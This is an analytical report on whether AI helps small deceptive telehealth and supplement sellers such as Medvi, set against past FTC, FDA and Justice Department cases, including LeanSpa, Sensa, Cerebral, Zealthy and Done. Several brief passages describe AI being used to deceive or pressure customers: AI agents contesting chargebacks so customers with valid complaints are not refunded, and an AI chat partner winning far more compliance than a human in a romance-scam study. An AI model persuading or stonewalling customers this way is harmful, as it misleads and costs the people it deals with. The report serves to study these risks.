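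Deceptive sellers differ from honest ones most in the complaints they face. Misled customers ask for their money back, and if they don't get it, they may dispute the charge with their bank (a chargeback). A company with too many chargebacks can lose its payment processor. On the platform that Fang and colleagues studied, three to five outsourced workers defended sellers against chargebacks, mostly with standard templates. AI agents raised the success rate by 15%, according to the company's own data team. Honest sellers can use such a tool against dishonest buyers, but deceptive sellers can also use it to avoid refunding customers who are right to complain.

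Some evidence on persuasion comes from romance-baiting, a crime in which a scammer builds an online relationship over weeks and then steers the victim into a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) found that 87% of the roughly 300 staff at one operation in Myanmar made first contact or built trust with victims, largely from scripts. The researchers also had 22 volunteers chat for a week with two partners, one human and one AI, and told them that both were people. The volunteers complied with 46% of the AI's requests and 18% of the human's.

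Twenty-two people is a small sample, and the result carries over only weakly to a company like Medvi, because telehealth customers usually decide from an advertisement and a checkout page, not after weeks of affectionate messages. The closest equivalent is probably a conversation with a customer trying to cancel a subscription, where a patient, likeable agent could be worth a lot to the seller.

These studies are least useful on compliance. A chatbot can compare an advertisement with the FTC's guidance in seconds, which would help a founder who wanted to obey the rules, but it can't run the clinical trial that a health claim may need. It can also produce paperwork that looks like compliance. According to Buntz, Medvi's website warned that some of its content might be AI-generated and that "no representation or warranty is made" about its accuracy. Such a disclaimer is easy to write, but it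 doesn't make a false claim lawful.

A telehealth company can't use AI to avoid the rules on licensed medical work. Hims & Hers' *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2025, says that a clinician generally needs a licence in the patient's own state and that some states require a live consultation. Most states also bar companies from practising medicine, so Hims & Hers contracts with physician-owned groups. But Perrone notes that nearly all telehealth visits begin with a questionnaire and that customers can still get approval for a drug within minutes.

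### The break-even point

A company breaks even when what it earns from its customers covers the costs that don't depend on how many customers it has:

**customers needed = fixed cost ÷ (margin per customer − cost of winning that customer)**

Fixed cost here means a year's salaries, software and other overheads. The margin is what remains of a customer's payments after the company pays for the drug, clinician, pharmacy and shipping. The cost of winning a customer is mostly advertising and commissions. The figures below are illustrative and don't describe any real company.

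| | Staff of twenty | Staff of two |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries, at $100,000 each | $2,000,000 | $200,000 |
| Software, AI tools and other overheads | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| **Fixed cost per year** | **$2,100,000** | **$300,000** |
| Margin per customer | $600 | $600 |
| Cost of winning a customer | $400 | $400 |
| **Customers needed per year** | **10,500** | **1,500** |

The $200 left over from each customer is plausible. The profit and customer numbers Telecare Aware gives for Medvi work out to $260 per customer.

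With these figures, a product that can attract only 5,000 buyers a year would ruin the company of twenty but make the pair $700,000. Smaller schemes therefore become worth trying, including ones aimed at a rare condition or a single state. More schemes can also run at once, because the fixed cost of one large team would pay for seven small ones. If an agency shuts one down, the founders have lost less and can start again more easily.

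A small team using AI still needs cash to win customers. Winning 1,500 customers at $400 each costs $600,000, twice the team's fixed cost. A founder with $20,000 can pay for 50 customers and then has to reinvest the revenue from them. A seller needs less cash up front if it pays affiliate marketers a commission on each sale instead of buying advertising in advance.

Low fixed costs explain why such companies can start, but not why one of them grows huge. At 250,000 customers, both companies in the example would earn $50 million before fixed costs, so the two-person company's $1.8 million advantage would hardly matter. If better advertising cut the cost of winning a customer from $400 to $300, the break-even point would fall to 7,000 customers for the staff of twenty and 1,000 for the staff of two. At 250,000 customers, either company would earn an extra $25 million a year. AI's effect on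 the persuasiveness of advertising therefore probably matters far more to a large company than the salaries AI saves.

A false claim that lowers the cost of winning each customer has the same effect on the formula, but it can also lead to refunds and chargebacks. If these reduce the margin from $600 to $450, only $50 is left from each customer, and the two-person company needs 6,000 customers instead of 1,500. The chargeback tools therefore matter a great deal to a deceptive seller.

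### Medvi and Hims & Hers

On paper, each Medvi employee brought in more than 200 times the sales of a Hims & Hers employee in 2025, but AI explains little of the difference.

Hims & Hers employs people to do work that Medvi buys from other companies. It owns the pharmacies that fill most of its prescriptions, along with a laboratory and other facilities, and employs the people who work there. In the United States, neither company employs the clinicians who prescribe to its customers. Hims & Hers had 1,586 of them working through its affiliated medical groups there, and including them lowers its sales per person from about $960,000 to about $580,000. At that rate, Medvi's sales would correspond to roughly 690 people. Nobody has published how much work Medvi's pharmacies, clinicians, agencies, affiliates and call handlers do for it, but if together they do as much as 690 people would, there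 is no difference in sales per person to explain.

Hims & Hers also uses AI to expand its services, according to its annual report. It is also an imperfect example of honest marketing to compare with Medvi. In November, the FTC (2026) announced that five states had joined its lawsuit alleging deceptive and unlawful privacy practices at Hims & Hers, which has disputed the government's claims. A fairer comparison would count all hours worked per million dollars of sales, whoever employed the workers.

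### Was it AI or outsourcing?

Some of the staff savings credited to AI came from outsourcing, including those on the medical side of Medvi's business. Other companies employed or contracted its pharmacists and prescribers, so no chatbot replaced them. Small teams were also selling dubious health products through contractors long before ChatGPT.

Outsourcing can lower the break-even point without any AI, because it replaces salaries with a fee for each customer. Suppose the two-person company pays outside firms an extra $100 per customer for the work that the other company's staff do. It then needs 3,000 customers to break even, while the company with twenty employees needs 10,500. Above 18,000 customers, however, the larger company makes more money, because its salaries stay the same while the smaller company's total fees grow with each customer.

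AI can do some of this work without the $100 charge per customer. Customer service is the best candidate. If each of 250,000 customers made contact twice a year for ten minutes, answering them would take about 45 full-time people. Medvi could have hired a call centre for this and still had two employees, so outsourcing probably accounts for most of the missing staff. AI reduced the remaining office work to an amount two people could manage.

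### Do honest companies gain as much?

Honest businesses can buy the same tools, and the best experiment suggests that their customers needn't suffer. Fang and colleagues found that AI raised sales in most of the jobs they tested, without increasing returns or lowering customer ratings. Smaller and newer sellers often seemed to gain more, although those estimates were imprecise. Cheaper honest competitors might even take customers from deceptive ones.

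But AI doesn't cut all costs equally. An honest seller who wants to advertise a 53-pound average weight loss has to run a study, and one who wants a doctor's endorsement has to find a doctor. AI has made both nearly free to fake, but has done much less to lower the cost of a real study or endorsement. Suppose the study costs $500,000. The honest two-person company then needs 4,000 customers to break even in its first year, while the one that invents the figure still needs 1,500. An honest seller can avoid the expense by not making the claim, but then has to compete with advertisements that make it.

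Fang and colleagues also found that newer and less active shoppers responded most to the AI tools. These shoppers probably needed the most help, which is good on an honest platform, but a deceptive seller might find them the easiest to mislead. None of these experiments compared honest sellers with deceptive ones, so the size of any advantage is a guess.

### Fewer people who could talk

Employees who write false copy or read the complaints can report things that outsiders don't know. A company with fewer employees has fewer potential whistleblowers and, if a case goes to court, fewer witnesses. As a made-up example, if each employee independently had a 5% chance of reporting the company in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be 64% with twenty employees and 10% with two. Two founders who share the profits are surely less likely to report than ordinary staff, and Medvi's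 two employees are brothers.

Some indirect evidence supports the argument. Gressel and colleagues point out that AI lacks the physical footprint that exposes scam compounds to police raids. Their research also depended on interviews with 145 insiders. Of these, 115 were low-level workers, mostly trafficking survivors, whose scripted conversations are the work that AI could most easily take over. If AI agents had done that work, there would have been far fewer people to interview. But forced labourers have reasons to talk that office workers don't. Having a large staff also doesn't guarantee that a business will get caught. These operations employ thousands of people, and according to Gressel and colleagues, fewer than 0.05% of the perpetrators are ever caught.

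Medvi's history doesn't settle whether small teams keep their secrets better. Reporters found the borrowed photographs and invented doctors in public sources, the FDA looked at a website, and customers and a former partner sued. Buntz's account mentions no source inside the company, which is what one would expect if small teams do keep secrets better. But the case also shows that a company that advertises to millions of people leaves a lot of public evidence.

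Outsourcing creates witnesses too, as The Offer's lawsuit against Medvi showed. But suppliers usually see only their own part of the business, and they have a reason to keep quiet while they are being paid. AI tools may also leave a record in saved prompts and chat logs, possibly a more detailed one than any employee could remember. But an agency can demand those logs only if it is already investigating the company, so they can't alert it to the deception as a witness could.

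## How well did regulators police supplement sellers before AI?

Small companies were using affiliates and invented endorsers to sell weight-loss products online years before AI tools could write the copy. Many sold dietary supplements, and how regulators dealt with them is the best available baseline for judging what AI has changed. The results were poor. The FTC stopped some sellers in court, but only after a year or more of sales, and products often stayed on the market with a banned ingredient still in them after an FDA warning.

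### The 1994 law

The Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994 (DSHEA) classifies supplements as a kind of food. A company can therefore sell a new supplement without first showing the FDA that it is safe and effective, which a drug company must do for a new drug. More than half of American adults take supplements, as Tucker, Fischer and colleagues (2018) note in *Unapproved Pharmaceutical Ingredients Included in Dietary Supplements*.

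The Act does limit what sellers can claim. A label may say that a product supports a normal function of the body, such as digestion, if it adds that the FDA has not evaluated the statement. A claim to treat or prevent a disease legally makes the product an unapproved drug. A promise of weight loss generally counts as a claim about bodily function unless the seller mentions obesity, so it may not break the FDA's rules. The seller still needs evidence for the promise, and enforcing that requirement is mainly the FTC's job.

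To remove a supplement as unsafe, the FDA has to show that it presents "a significant or unreasonable risk of illness or injury", according to *ISSN exercise & sports nutrition review update*. It doesn't have to show that anyone has been hurt. The agency usually learns about dangerous products only once they are on sale, through inspections, import checks, complaints and reports of side effects. Many of those reports never reach it. In one three-year period, poison control centres received over 1,000 more reports about supplements than the FDA did. The agency banned the stimulant ephedrine from supplements in 2004, ten years after the Act, but tests still found it in weight-loss products in 2010 and 2012.

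### LeanSpa and LeadClick

LeanSpa sold acai berry and "colon cleanse" pills for weight loss. Its owner, Boris Mizhen, also controlled two sister companies, and the American one shared LeanSpa's office suite in Branford, Connecticut. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2011) accused them of misleading customers about both the pills and the price.

Affiliate marketers drew customers to LeanSpa through fake news websites with addresses such as channel8health.com. According to the FTC, the sites often carried the logos of CNN or Fox News, and invented reporters described losing as much as 25 pounds in four weeks. A link led to LeanSpa's site, which offered a trial for a shipping fee of $4.95 or less. The FTC alleged that LeanSpa then charged customers' cards $79.99 or more every month, typically without their knowledge, and made it very hard to cancel.

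The fake sites were running by September 2010, and by November the Connecticut Better Business Bureau was passing on complaints about them. The FTC and the state of Connecticut sued on November 7, 2011, and a week later a federal court froze the defendants' assets. The response lag, the time from a deceptive practice's start or first public report to an agency action that constrains it, was about 14 months. By then LeanSpa had allegedly taken more than $25 million from customers. The settlement, announced in January 2014, required the defendants to surrender assets worth an estimated $7.3 million. The FTC sent customers refunds totaling about $4 million in 2015 and 2019, roughly 16% of what they had allegedly paid.

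LeanSpa's main source of affiliates was LeadClick, a network that matched sellers with people who would advertise for them. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, described the business in *FTC v. LeadClick Media, LLC* (2016). Eight to ten people worked in LeadClick's affiliate division in 2011. LeanSpa typically owed LeadClick $35 to $45 for each customer who signed up for a trial, and LeadClick passed 80% to 90% of that on to the affiliate. LeadClick billed LeanSpa $22 million in about a year, of which LeanSpa paid only $11.9 million. At $35 to $45 each, the $22 million would mean roughly 490,000 to 630,000 sign-ups.

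LeadClick's staff knew about the fake news sites, approved them and sometimes edited them, though they didn't build them. The FTC's investigator could identify 24 affiliate sites that had each sent at least 1,000 people to LeanSpa, and all were fake news sites. When one nervous affiliate considered removing his fake reporter's picture, a LeadClick employee told him to keep it and add the word "advertorial". The employee later advised him to stop mentioning acai, because pages without it were getting far more sign-ups. Even without AI, a few people sharing results could test their copy well enough to sell many pills.

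The FTC learned about LeadClick only from evidence in the LeanSpa lawsuit. When it added LeadClick to the case in July 2012, the network had been closed for ten months. According to the FTC, a district court ruled in 2015 that the fake sites were deceptive and that LeadClick was responsible for them because it had recruited, approved and paid the affiliates. The court ordered LeadClick to give up the $11.9 million. The Second Circuit upheld that order in September 2016, which the FTC called the first appeals court decision to hold an affiliate network's operator liable for deception by its marketers. It is unclear how much the FTC collected. LeadClick owed its parent group about $16 million when it closed, and the refunds to LeanSpa's customers came to less than LeanSpa's side had surrendered.

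LeanSpa was the FTC's eleventh case over fake news sites for supplements, and the other ten had begun together in April 2011. The agency also pursued other networks. Clickbooth agreed to pay $2 million, according to the FTC. Coleadium, which traded as Ads4Dough, agreed to pay $1 million and was required under FTC terms to monitor its affiliates. Together, the suits against sellers, affiliates and networks probably made fake news sites riskier to use than the LeanSpa case alone could have.

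### Sensa and HCG Diet Direct

Sensa was a flavoured powder that customers were supposed to sprinkle on their food to feel full sooner. It cost $59 a month plus shipping, and its marketers promised weight loss without dieting or extra exercise. Unlike LeanSpa, Sensa sold through well-known shops such as Costco and GNC, as well as on television and online. US sales between 2008 and 2012 came to more than $364 million, according to the FTC's complaint.

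The FTC charged two companies, former chief executive Adam Goldenberg, and Alan Hirsch, the doctor who created the powder. Hirsch had run two of the studies that Sensa's advertisements cited as proof, but the FTC alleged that those studies didn't prove the advertised claims. It also alleged that the advertisements didn't disclose that some customers who praised the product had received $1,000 or $5,000, or trips to Los Angeles. SENSA Products stressed in *SENSA® Revises Advertising Claims, Settles FTC Consent Order* (2014) that the settlement involved no admission of wrongdoing and didn't question the powder's safety.

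That settlement came in January 2014, more than five years after sales began. The order imposed a judgment of $46.5 million, but the companies had to pay only $26.5 million, about 7% of Sensa's sales, because they couldn't afford the rest. That December the FTC posted 477,083 refund cheques averaging about $55, less than the price of one month's supply. A lawyer quoted in NutraIngredients-USA's *Payouts begin in massive FTC weight loss settlement* (2014) called the settlement one of the bigger ones he had seen, since most were between $1 million and $5 million.

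HCG Diet Direct, an Arizona company, sold diluted drops of a pregnancy hormone for $200 per 40-day supply and claimed people could lose up to a pound a day. FTC and FDA staff sent it a joint warning letter in November 2011. The company kept selling, and it made most of its $3 million in sales between January 2009 and late 2012. When it settled in January 2014, the FTC suspended the entire $3.2 million judgment because neither the company nor its director, Clint Ethington, could pay.

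| Business | People in the public record | Money taken | Time to a binding order | Refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeanSpa | One owner; staff unknown | Over $25 million (alleged) | About 14 months | About $4 million |
| LeadClick | Eight to ten staff in its affiliate division | $11.9 million from LeanSpa | Closed before the FTC sued | Unclear |
| Sensa | Two people charged; staff unknown | Over $364 million (alleged) | More than five years | $26 million |
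| HCG Diet Direct | One director; staff unknown | Over $3 million | About five years | None |

The headcount is known for only one of the four, LeadClick, so the baseline is rough. Still, small operations clearly existed. In *Researchers Find Banned Substances in Recalled Weight-Loss, Sports Supplements* (Long, 2014), an FDA spokeswoman describes sellers of drug-tainted supplements who work from their homes and are hard to locate. LeanSpa also relied on outsiders for advertising and payment processing, much as Medvi later did for most of its work.

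The size that such a business can reach looks new. Medvi sold more in 2025 than Sensa did in five years, even though national retail chains carried Sensa. AI doesn't explain all of that difference, because GLP-1 drugs cost far more than Sensa's flavoured powder.

### Supplements on sale after an FDA warning

When the FDA finds an illegal drug in a supplement, it can warn the public, send the maker a warning letter or press for a recall. Pieter Cohen, a doctor at Harvard Medical School, and his colleagues did three studies of what happened afterwards, in which they bought and tested products that were still on sale.

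| FDA action | Products bought | Time of purchase | Contained a banned ingredient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls, 2009 to 2012 | 27, out of 274 recalled | On average 34 months after the recall | 18 of 27 (67%) |
| Public notices, 2013 to 2016 | 12 | 2017 | 9 of 12 (75%) |
| Warning letters, 2015, 2016 and 2019 | 9, out of 31 named in the letters | On average six years after the letter | 5 of 9 (56%) |

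In the recall study, 17 of the 27 products contained the same drug that had led to the recall. The president of the Council for Responsible Nutrition (CRN), a trade association, replied that the FDA had succeeded with 93% of the 274 products, since only 18 were found to be still tainted. CRN (2014) accused the medical journal of exaggerating, though it also said there was no excuse for even one unsafe product. The 93% is too generous, because Cohen and colleagues tested only products sold for certain purposes, and only where the name, maker and distributor matched the recall notice, so a renamed product counts as a success. But the study may also overstate the problem, because the researchers couldn't tell whether all the tainted bottles dated from after the recall.

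Carome (2022), in *Outrage of the Month*, reports that the warning-letter study followed 31 products from 18 companies, and that the makers had recalled only one. Of the nine still on sale in January 2022, two contained the stimulant that the FDA had objected to, and others had different banned ingredients. Four of the nine listed a banned ingredient on the label. Long (2022), in *Research: Stimulants remain in supplements years after FDA warning letters*, adds that one serving of a product contained 145.5 milligrams of the stimulant DMHA, more than four times the largest amount in a German medicine that used it.

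These results show that a warning letter doesn't reliably get an illegal product off the market, but not how often letters work. Twenty-two of the 31 products were no longer on sale, though some may have returned under other names. Without a comparison group of similar products that got no letter, we can't tell how many of the 22 would have disappeared anyway. Four of the nine products still on sale tested clean, possibly because their makers had changed the formula in response to the letter.

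The samples were also small and limited to products containing drugs or stimulants. *Presence and Quantity of Botanical Ingredients With Purported Performance-Enhancing Properties* found banned ingredients in 12% of a sample of sports supplements. The rate was much higher among the products that had received letters, which suggests the FDA was right to worry about them, though comparing two small samples is risky.

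A letter about advertising, like the FDA's letter to Medvi, may be easier to obey, because deleting a phrase from a website takes little work, whereas removing a stimulant may ruin the product's appeal. But HCG Diet Direct went on selling its drops after receiving a letter that dealt partly with advertising claims.

Trade groups that had disputed the recall study were much more sympathetic to the warning-letter study. CRN's general counsel said that letters alone didn't frighten bad actors enough. Daniel Fabricant, a former head of the FDA's supplement division, blamed a lack of will. He said that companies have 15 days to answer a letter, and that failing to do so is supposed to lead to seizure or an injunction. The FDA wanted clearer powers over illegal products sold as supplements. Cohen thought the agency already had enough power to remove the ones he had tested, but he also wanted companies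 to list their products with it before selling them.

### The 2023 notice to advertisers

A company that breaks the general ban on deception usually pays no fine for a first offence unless it knew that the FTC had already found the same practice unlawful in an earlier case. To give companies that knowledge, the FTC (2023) sent notices in April 2023 to about 670 sellers of over-the-counter drugs, homeopathic products, supplements or functional foods. The notices cited past rulings on substantiation and warned of penalties of up to $50,120 per violation. According to FDA Law Blog's *The FTC Asserts Its Penalty Offense Authority (Again)* (2023), the agency had revived this neglected power in 2021, after a Supreme Court decision limited its ability to recover money.

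The notices accused nobody of wrongdoing. Nutritional Outlook points out that the recipients included Bayer and General Mills, which are not the sellers most likely to take customers' money and disappear. The FTC can only send notices to businesses it knows about, and a seller that starts up after a mailing won't have received one. The notices therefore seem better suited to large, established advertisers than to a new company with two employees.

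Industry lawyers also doubted that the notice would hold up in court. *Petition for withdrawal of notice of penalty offenses* (2023), from CHPA, a trade group for makers of non-prescription medicines and supplements, argued that the notice demanded more evidence than the law requires and that receiving it didn't amount to "actual knowledge" of a violation. A commentary in Natural Products Insider said that only one court case had interpreted the relevant provision. But Samuel Levine, then the FTC's head of consumer protection, said the agency was on "solid ground", according to Citeline's *US FTC Says It's On 'Solid Ground' To Bring Cases*. It is unclear whether the FTC has since used the notice to win a penalty from any recipient, so the notice's effect on advertising is unknown.

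### What stopped sellers, and who came back

Court orders that froze assets had the clearest effect. Within about two weeks of the FTC's lawsuit against LeanSpa, a court had ordered the company to stop the practices, frozen its money and appointed a temporary receiver. The Sensa and HCG Diet Direct orders did less for past customers, but they barred both businesses from promising weight loss again without evidence from two controlled human trials.

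The FDA relied on much weaker measures. Tucker and colleagues examined 776 entries in its database of drug-tainted supplements from 2007 to 2016. Makers voluntarily recalled the products in 46% of cases. In another 44%, the agency only notified the public, which doesn't take a product off sale. In 2015 and 2016, more than 80% of entries involved only a public notice. The FDA may often not have known whom to pursue, since its warnings from 2012 to 2016 named no company for 69% of the products.

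That also makes it impossible to say how often sellers came back under new names. In the database, only 28 of 746 products (3.8%) tested positive again at least six months after an earlier warning, and most of those had a new illegal ingredient the next time. The true rate of repeat offending is probably much higher, because the FDA tests only some of the products on the market and a renamed pill looks like a new one. Sellers can change names easily. Mizhen's companies, for example, sold pills as LeanSpa, NutraSlim, QuickDetox and SlimFuel.

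People are easier to trace than brands. Microsoft had already sued Mizhen over alleged attempts to cheat its spam filters, according to Word to the Wise's *More legal problems for Boris* (2011). In June 2026, the FTC asked a court to hold the supplement company Amare Global and its former chief science officer, Shawn Talbott, in contempt. National Law Review's *FTC Announces Contempt Motion Against Dietary Supplement Provider* (2026) explains that an existing order banned Talbott and people working with him from making false or unsupported health claims. The new accusations are unproven, but the order names Talbott, so it would still apply to him if he changed brands.

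## What have regulators done about telehealth companies?

Supplement sellers mostly faced civil orders and warning letters, and so have most telehealth companies. But telehealth companies sell prescription drugs, some of them addictive, which gives prosecutors laws that they couldn't use against a seller of acai pills. The main cases stood as follows in early December 2026:

| Company | Who acted | Main subject | Legal status |
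|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebral | FTC and Justice Department | Privacy, cancellation, stimulant prescribing | Settlement on privacy and billing; admissions on prescribing |
| Zealthy | Justice Department, with the FTC | Billing, prescriptions by unlicensed staff | Allegations; case pending |
| Done | Justice Department | Illegal distribution of Adderall, insurance fraud | Jury convicted two executives |
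| NextMed | FTC | Prices, testimonials, weight-loss claims | Consent order; no court finding |
| Hims & Hers | FTC and seven states | Billing, cancellation, privacy | Allegations, which the company denies |
| Sellers of compounded GLP-1 drugs | FDA | Claims and branding on websites | Warning letters; no court finding |

### Cerebral and its founder's next company

Cerebral started selling online mental health care by subscription in October 2019 and signed up hundreds of thousands of patients. In February 2021 it began letting its clinicians prescribe stimulants such as Adderall for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). According to the Justice Department's *Telehealth Company Cerebral Agrees to Pay Over $3.6 Million*, managers tracked how often a first 30-minute appointment led to a prescription and tried to raise the rate to 95%, a target with no basis in medical research. Supervisors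 could earn bonuses when their clinicians' rates rose. The goal was to prescribe stimulants to all or nearly all patients who had ADHD and no other condition.

In November 2024 Cerebral signed a non-prosecution agreement, which means prosecutors won't charge it if it keeps to certain terms. It admitted to weak controls against drug misuse. At least one patient whom Cerebral had flagged for misusing stimulants then got them from several of its clinicians. The company gave up $3.65 million, and prosecutors deferred a further fine of $2.9 million. It had stopped prescribing controlled substances two years earlier.

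The FTC had settled a separate case over Cerebral's marketing and billing that April. The FTC alleged that Cerebral promised confidentiality while passing data on nearly 3.2 million people to companies such as LinkedIn, Snapchat and TikTok. It also alleged that Cerebral told customers they could "cancel anytime", then kept charging them during a cancellation process that often took days. Cerebral added an easier cancellation button in April 2020, but Kyle Robertson, then the chief executive, allegedly had it removed after two weeks because cancellations rose.

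Cerebral agreed to pay nearly $5.1 million for refunds and $2 million of a $10 million penalty. Across its two settlements, it had to pay about $10.7 million, and the government suspended or deferred about $10.9 million because the company couldn't afford to pay more.

Robertson didn't settle. In May 2022, the month he left Cerebral, he founded another telehealth company, Zealthy, whose products include GLP-1 weight-loss programmes. The government added Zealthy to the lawsuit on May 31, 2024, alleging that it too billed customers without proper consent and made cancelling difficult. The Justice Department's *United States Sues Telehealth Providers and Executives for Unfair and Deceptive Conduct* also accuses Robertson and another Cerebral executive of having employees pose as patients and post fake reviews.

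The lawsuit didn't stop Zealthy from selling. Fierce Healthcare's *DOJ seeks immediate asset freeze, receivership against telehealth company Zealthy* reports that the government later obtained new documents and asked the court to freeze the company's assets. A new and much more serious allegation was that call-centre workers abroad, who had no medical licence, had ordered prescriptions in the names of doctors who didn't know about it. One doctor's identity was reportedly used on 8,000 prescriptions, according to Telecare Aware's *Teleprescriber Zealthy–and CEO Kyle Robertson–accused of asset fraud*.

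Zealthy's executives also allegedly bought the company's own subscriptions by credit card to make its chargeback rate look better. If customers dispute 20 of 1,000 payments, the rate is 2%. Another 1,000 undisputed payments from insiders would lower it to 1%, which would look like an improvement to a bank that watches only the rate.

None of this is proven, and the FTC lists the case as pending. The 2024 order binds only Cerebral, so the government had no obvious way to hold Robertson in contempt for what happened at Zealthy. The FTC needed new claims against Robertson, whereas with Shawn Talbott, the supplement executive, it could rely on an order that already named him.

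### Done: the only case to reach a jury

Done Global also sold ADHD treatment by monthly subscription. In June 2024 federal agents arrested its founder, Ruthia He, and its clinical president, David Brody. Fierce Healthcare's *Founder of telehealth startup Done convicted in Adderall fraud scheme* describes the case as the first federal prosecution of a telehealth company's alleged illegal drug distribution. In November 2025 a San Francisco jury convicted both executives of distributing controlled substances and conspiring to commit health care fraud. It also convicted Ruthia He of conspiring to obstruct justice. On July 7, 2026, the court sentenced her to six years in prison and Brody to two, and fined each $1 million.

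The IRS's *Founder/CEO and clinical president of digital health company sentenced* (2026) gives the government's account of the trial evidence. Done spent over $40 million on social media advertisements, some of which led people who were merely inattentive to think they had ADHD. It capped first appointments at half the usual length. Some clinicians earned up to $60,000 a month by signing Adderall prescriptions every 30 seconds. After the first diagnosis, software generated a message that the patient wanted a refill, and a clinician approved the refill, in some cases after the patient had died. Brody prescribed 394,324 pills to 6,559 members he had never examined. In total, the scheme distributed more than 37 million pills.

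Having a licensed clinician sign every prescription was not a defence. Arnall Golden Gregory's *When Telehealth Prescribing Becomes Drug Trafficking* warns that prosecutors may treat a platform's design, including automatic refills and limits on appointment length, as evidence of intent. Founders who automate these decisions may therefore be creating evidence that prosecutors can use against them.

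Some of the evidence of what the two executives knew came from their conversations with staff. Clinical leaders had repeatedly warned them of legal consequences. Ruthia He told employees who raised concerns that she would buy a luxury car for the first person to get arrested. Brody told a worried prescriber to go ahead and not worry about jail. A company with two employees would have far fewer of these conversations, so there would be less evidence of this kind.

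Ruthia He also tried to destroy evidence. After a grand jury subpoena arrived, she told employees to move sensitive discussions to encrypted apps, and she deleted documents. This didn't protect her from prosecution, but it shows how much a case like this depends on records that the suspects control.

After the verdict, prosecutors indicted Done, the company, on similar allegations, according to Ropes & Gray's *DOJ's Done Global Telehealth Prosecution Signals Expanded Criminal Risk* (2026). But the convictions are a poor guide to what could happen to a GLP-1 seller. Semaglutide and tirzepatide aren't controlled substances, so the drug distribution charges wouldn't apply. Customers usually pay for compounded drugs themselves, so there is usually no insurer to defraud. Prosecutors could still use general fraud law or the criminal provisions of the drug statute, but they would need different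 evidence from that used to convict in the Done case.

### NextMed's settlement

NextMed is the closest of these cases to Medvi. The company sold weight-loss memberships that gave customers access to clinicians who could prescribe GLP-1 drugs, and the FTC's allegations were about its advertising and billing. The FTC announced the case on July 14, 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Uses Its Consumer Protection Powers to Regulate Sellers of GLP-1s* (2025).

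Kelley Drye's *The FTC Takes a ShOt at Telehealth Program for Allegedly Deceptive Pricing* summarises the FTC's complaint against NextMed. The advertised price of $79 or $99 a month allegedly didn't cover the drug, laboratory tests or medical appointments, and it required a one-year commitment with a fee for leaving early. NextMed also allegedly claimed that its members lost 53 pounds on average without knowing their starting weights, which drugs they took or for how long.

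Employees and family members who had never used the service allegedly wrote some of the testimonials. NextMed also allegedly disputed bad reviews without good reason and offered customers Amazon gift cards to change or remove theirs. The complaint covers conduct from early 2022, before ChatGPT existed, when a company that wanted fake customers needed real people to pose as them.

The FTC also alleged that NextMed lacked the staff or technology to process cancellations and refunds on time. The Better Business Bureau had contacted the company about a surge in complaints in late 2022. AI agents could process cancellations and refunds cheaply, but a company that profits from delays has little reason to buy them for that purpose.

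NextMed settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The FTC voted 2-0 in December 2025 to approve the final order. NextMed, its founder Robert Epstein and its chief executive Frank Leonardo must pay $150,000, which may be too little to deter anyone. The order bars them from misrepresenting what a telehealth service costs or whether a review comes from a real customer, and it requires them to get informed consent before billing. Because it names both men, it would still apply to them at a new company, unlike Cerebral's order, which did not apply to Robertson at his. But the terms the FTC announced do not bar them from working in telehealth.

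The order is also looser about evidence than the orders against Sensa and HCG Diet Direct, which required two controlled human trials for weight-loss claims. NextMed needs evidence that experts in the field would accept, but the order doesn't specify a type of test. Kelley Drye, a law firm, saw this as a possible benefit for the industry. The looser standard is reasonable for a claim about how much weight members typically lose, since good records would show that. A trial is better suited to testing whether a drug works.

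### Hims & Hers

Hims & Hers is a much larger company, with more than 2,000 employees. The financial press reported in August 2025 that the FTC was looking into its advertising and cancellation process, according to an investor law firm's press release in National Law Review (2025). On July 29, 2026, the FTC sued the company together with Utah and Los Angeles County's lawyers, who acted for California. Its shares fell as much as 16% that day, according to Insurance Journal's *Hims & Hers Sued by FTC, Utah in Federal Court* (2026). Medvi is privately owned, so it has no public share price that a lawsuit could lower.

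The suit makes three main accusations. One is that Hims & Hers advertised "free" consultations and then billed customers for prescription subscriptions they had not yet seen. Perrone quotes the FTC's complaint that customers had "virtually no opportunity to review the provider's recommended treatment" before the company charged them. Another is that cancelling was needlessly hard. According to the FTC, some customers had to choose "add/remove items from order" and go through several steps before they saw the word "cancel".

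The third accusation concerns privacy. Rijo (2026), in *Hims & Hers faces seven states*, reports that the company allegedly uploaded about 14 million customer email addresses to Meta. Its website also allegedly sent advertising platforms roughly 8 million tracking events tied to medical treatments. A tracking event records something a visitor did on the site, such as opening a page about a particular drug.

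HIPAA, the main federal medical privacy law, generally doesn't cover telehealth companies that sell prescriptions, Perrone explains, so the FTC usually has to show that a company broke its own privacy promise. Hims & Hers had described its service as "100% online, private and secure". A company that promised nothing would be harder to sue on those grounds. Florida has since added a claim that the data sharing was unfair as well as deceptive, which might also work against companies that made no such promise.

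Arizona, Florida, Nebraska, Ohio and Wisconsin joined the case on November 10, raising the number of counts from 9 to 16. All seven new counts rest on the five states' own laws and mostly cover conduct already alleged in the original nine. The main change is that the defendants could have to pay more. Florida, for example, can seek up to $50,000 per violation. Six of the seven states now in the case also joined the federal claims about subscriptions, which only the FTC had brought in July.

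Hims & Hers has called the case "an effort to generate headlines at our expense" and says it will fight. No court has ruled on any of the claims. The company could also argue that the suit stretches the law. Alston & Bird's *FTC and States Sue Hims & Hers over Subscription Billing* (2026) describes it as an attempt to expand what counts as a "material term" that a subscription seller must disclose. If the FTC wins on that point, all subscription sellers, including small ones, will have to disclose more, and if it loses, it will have a weaker law to use against them.

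Besides a promise to stop, the plaintiffs want restitution for customers, civil penalties and the surrender of profits, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah Sues Hims & Hers for Charging Consumers Without Consent* (2026). A large company is a better target for such a claim because it has assets to pay with and can't easily disappear. Winning one case also helps more people, since a large company has hundreds of thousands or millions of customers.

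Those are good reasons to sue a company like Hims & Hers, but they don't depend on how blatant the deception is. The suit doesn't accuse the company of inventing doctors or borrowing photographs, both of which Medvi's marketing did. The FTC may be investigating sellers like Medvi in private, but it has made public little against them besides the NextMed order.

### The FDA's form letters

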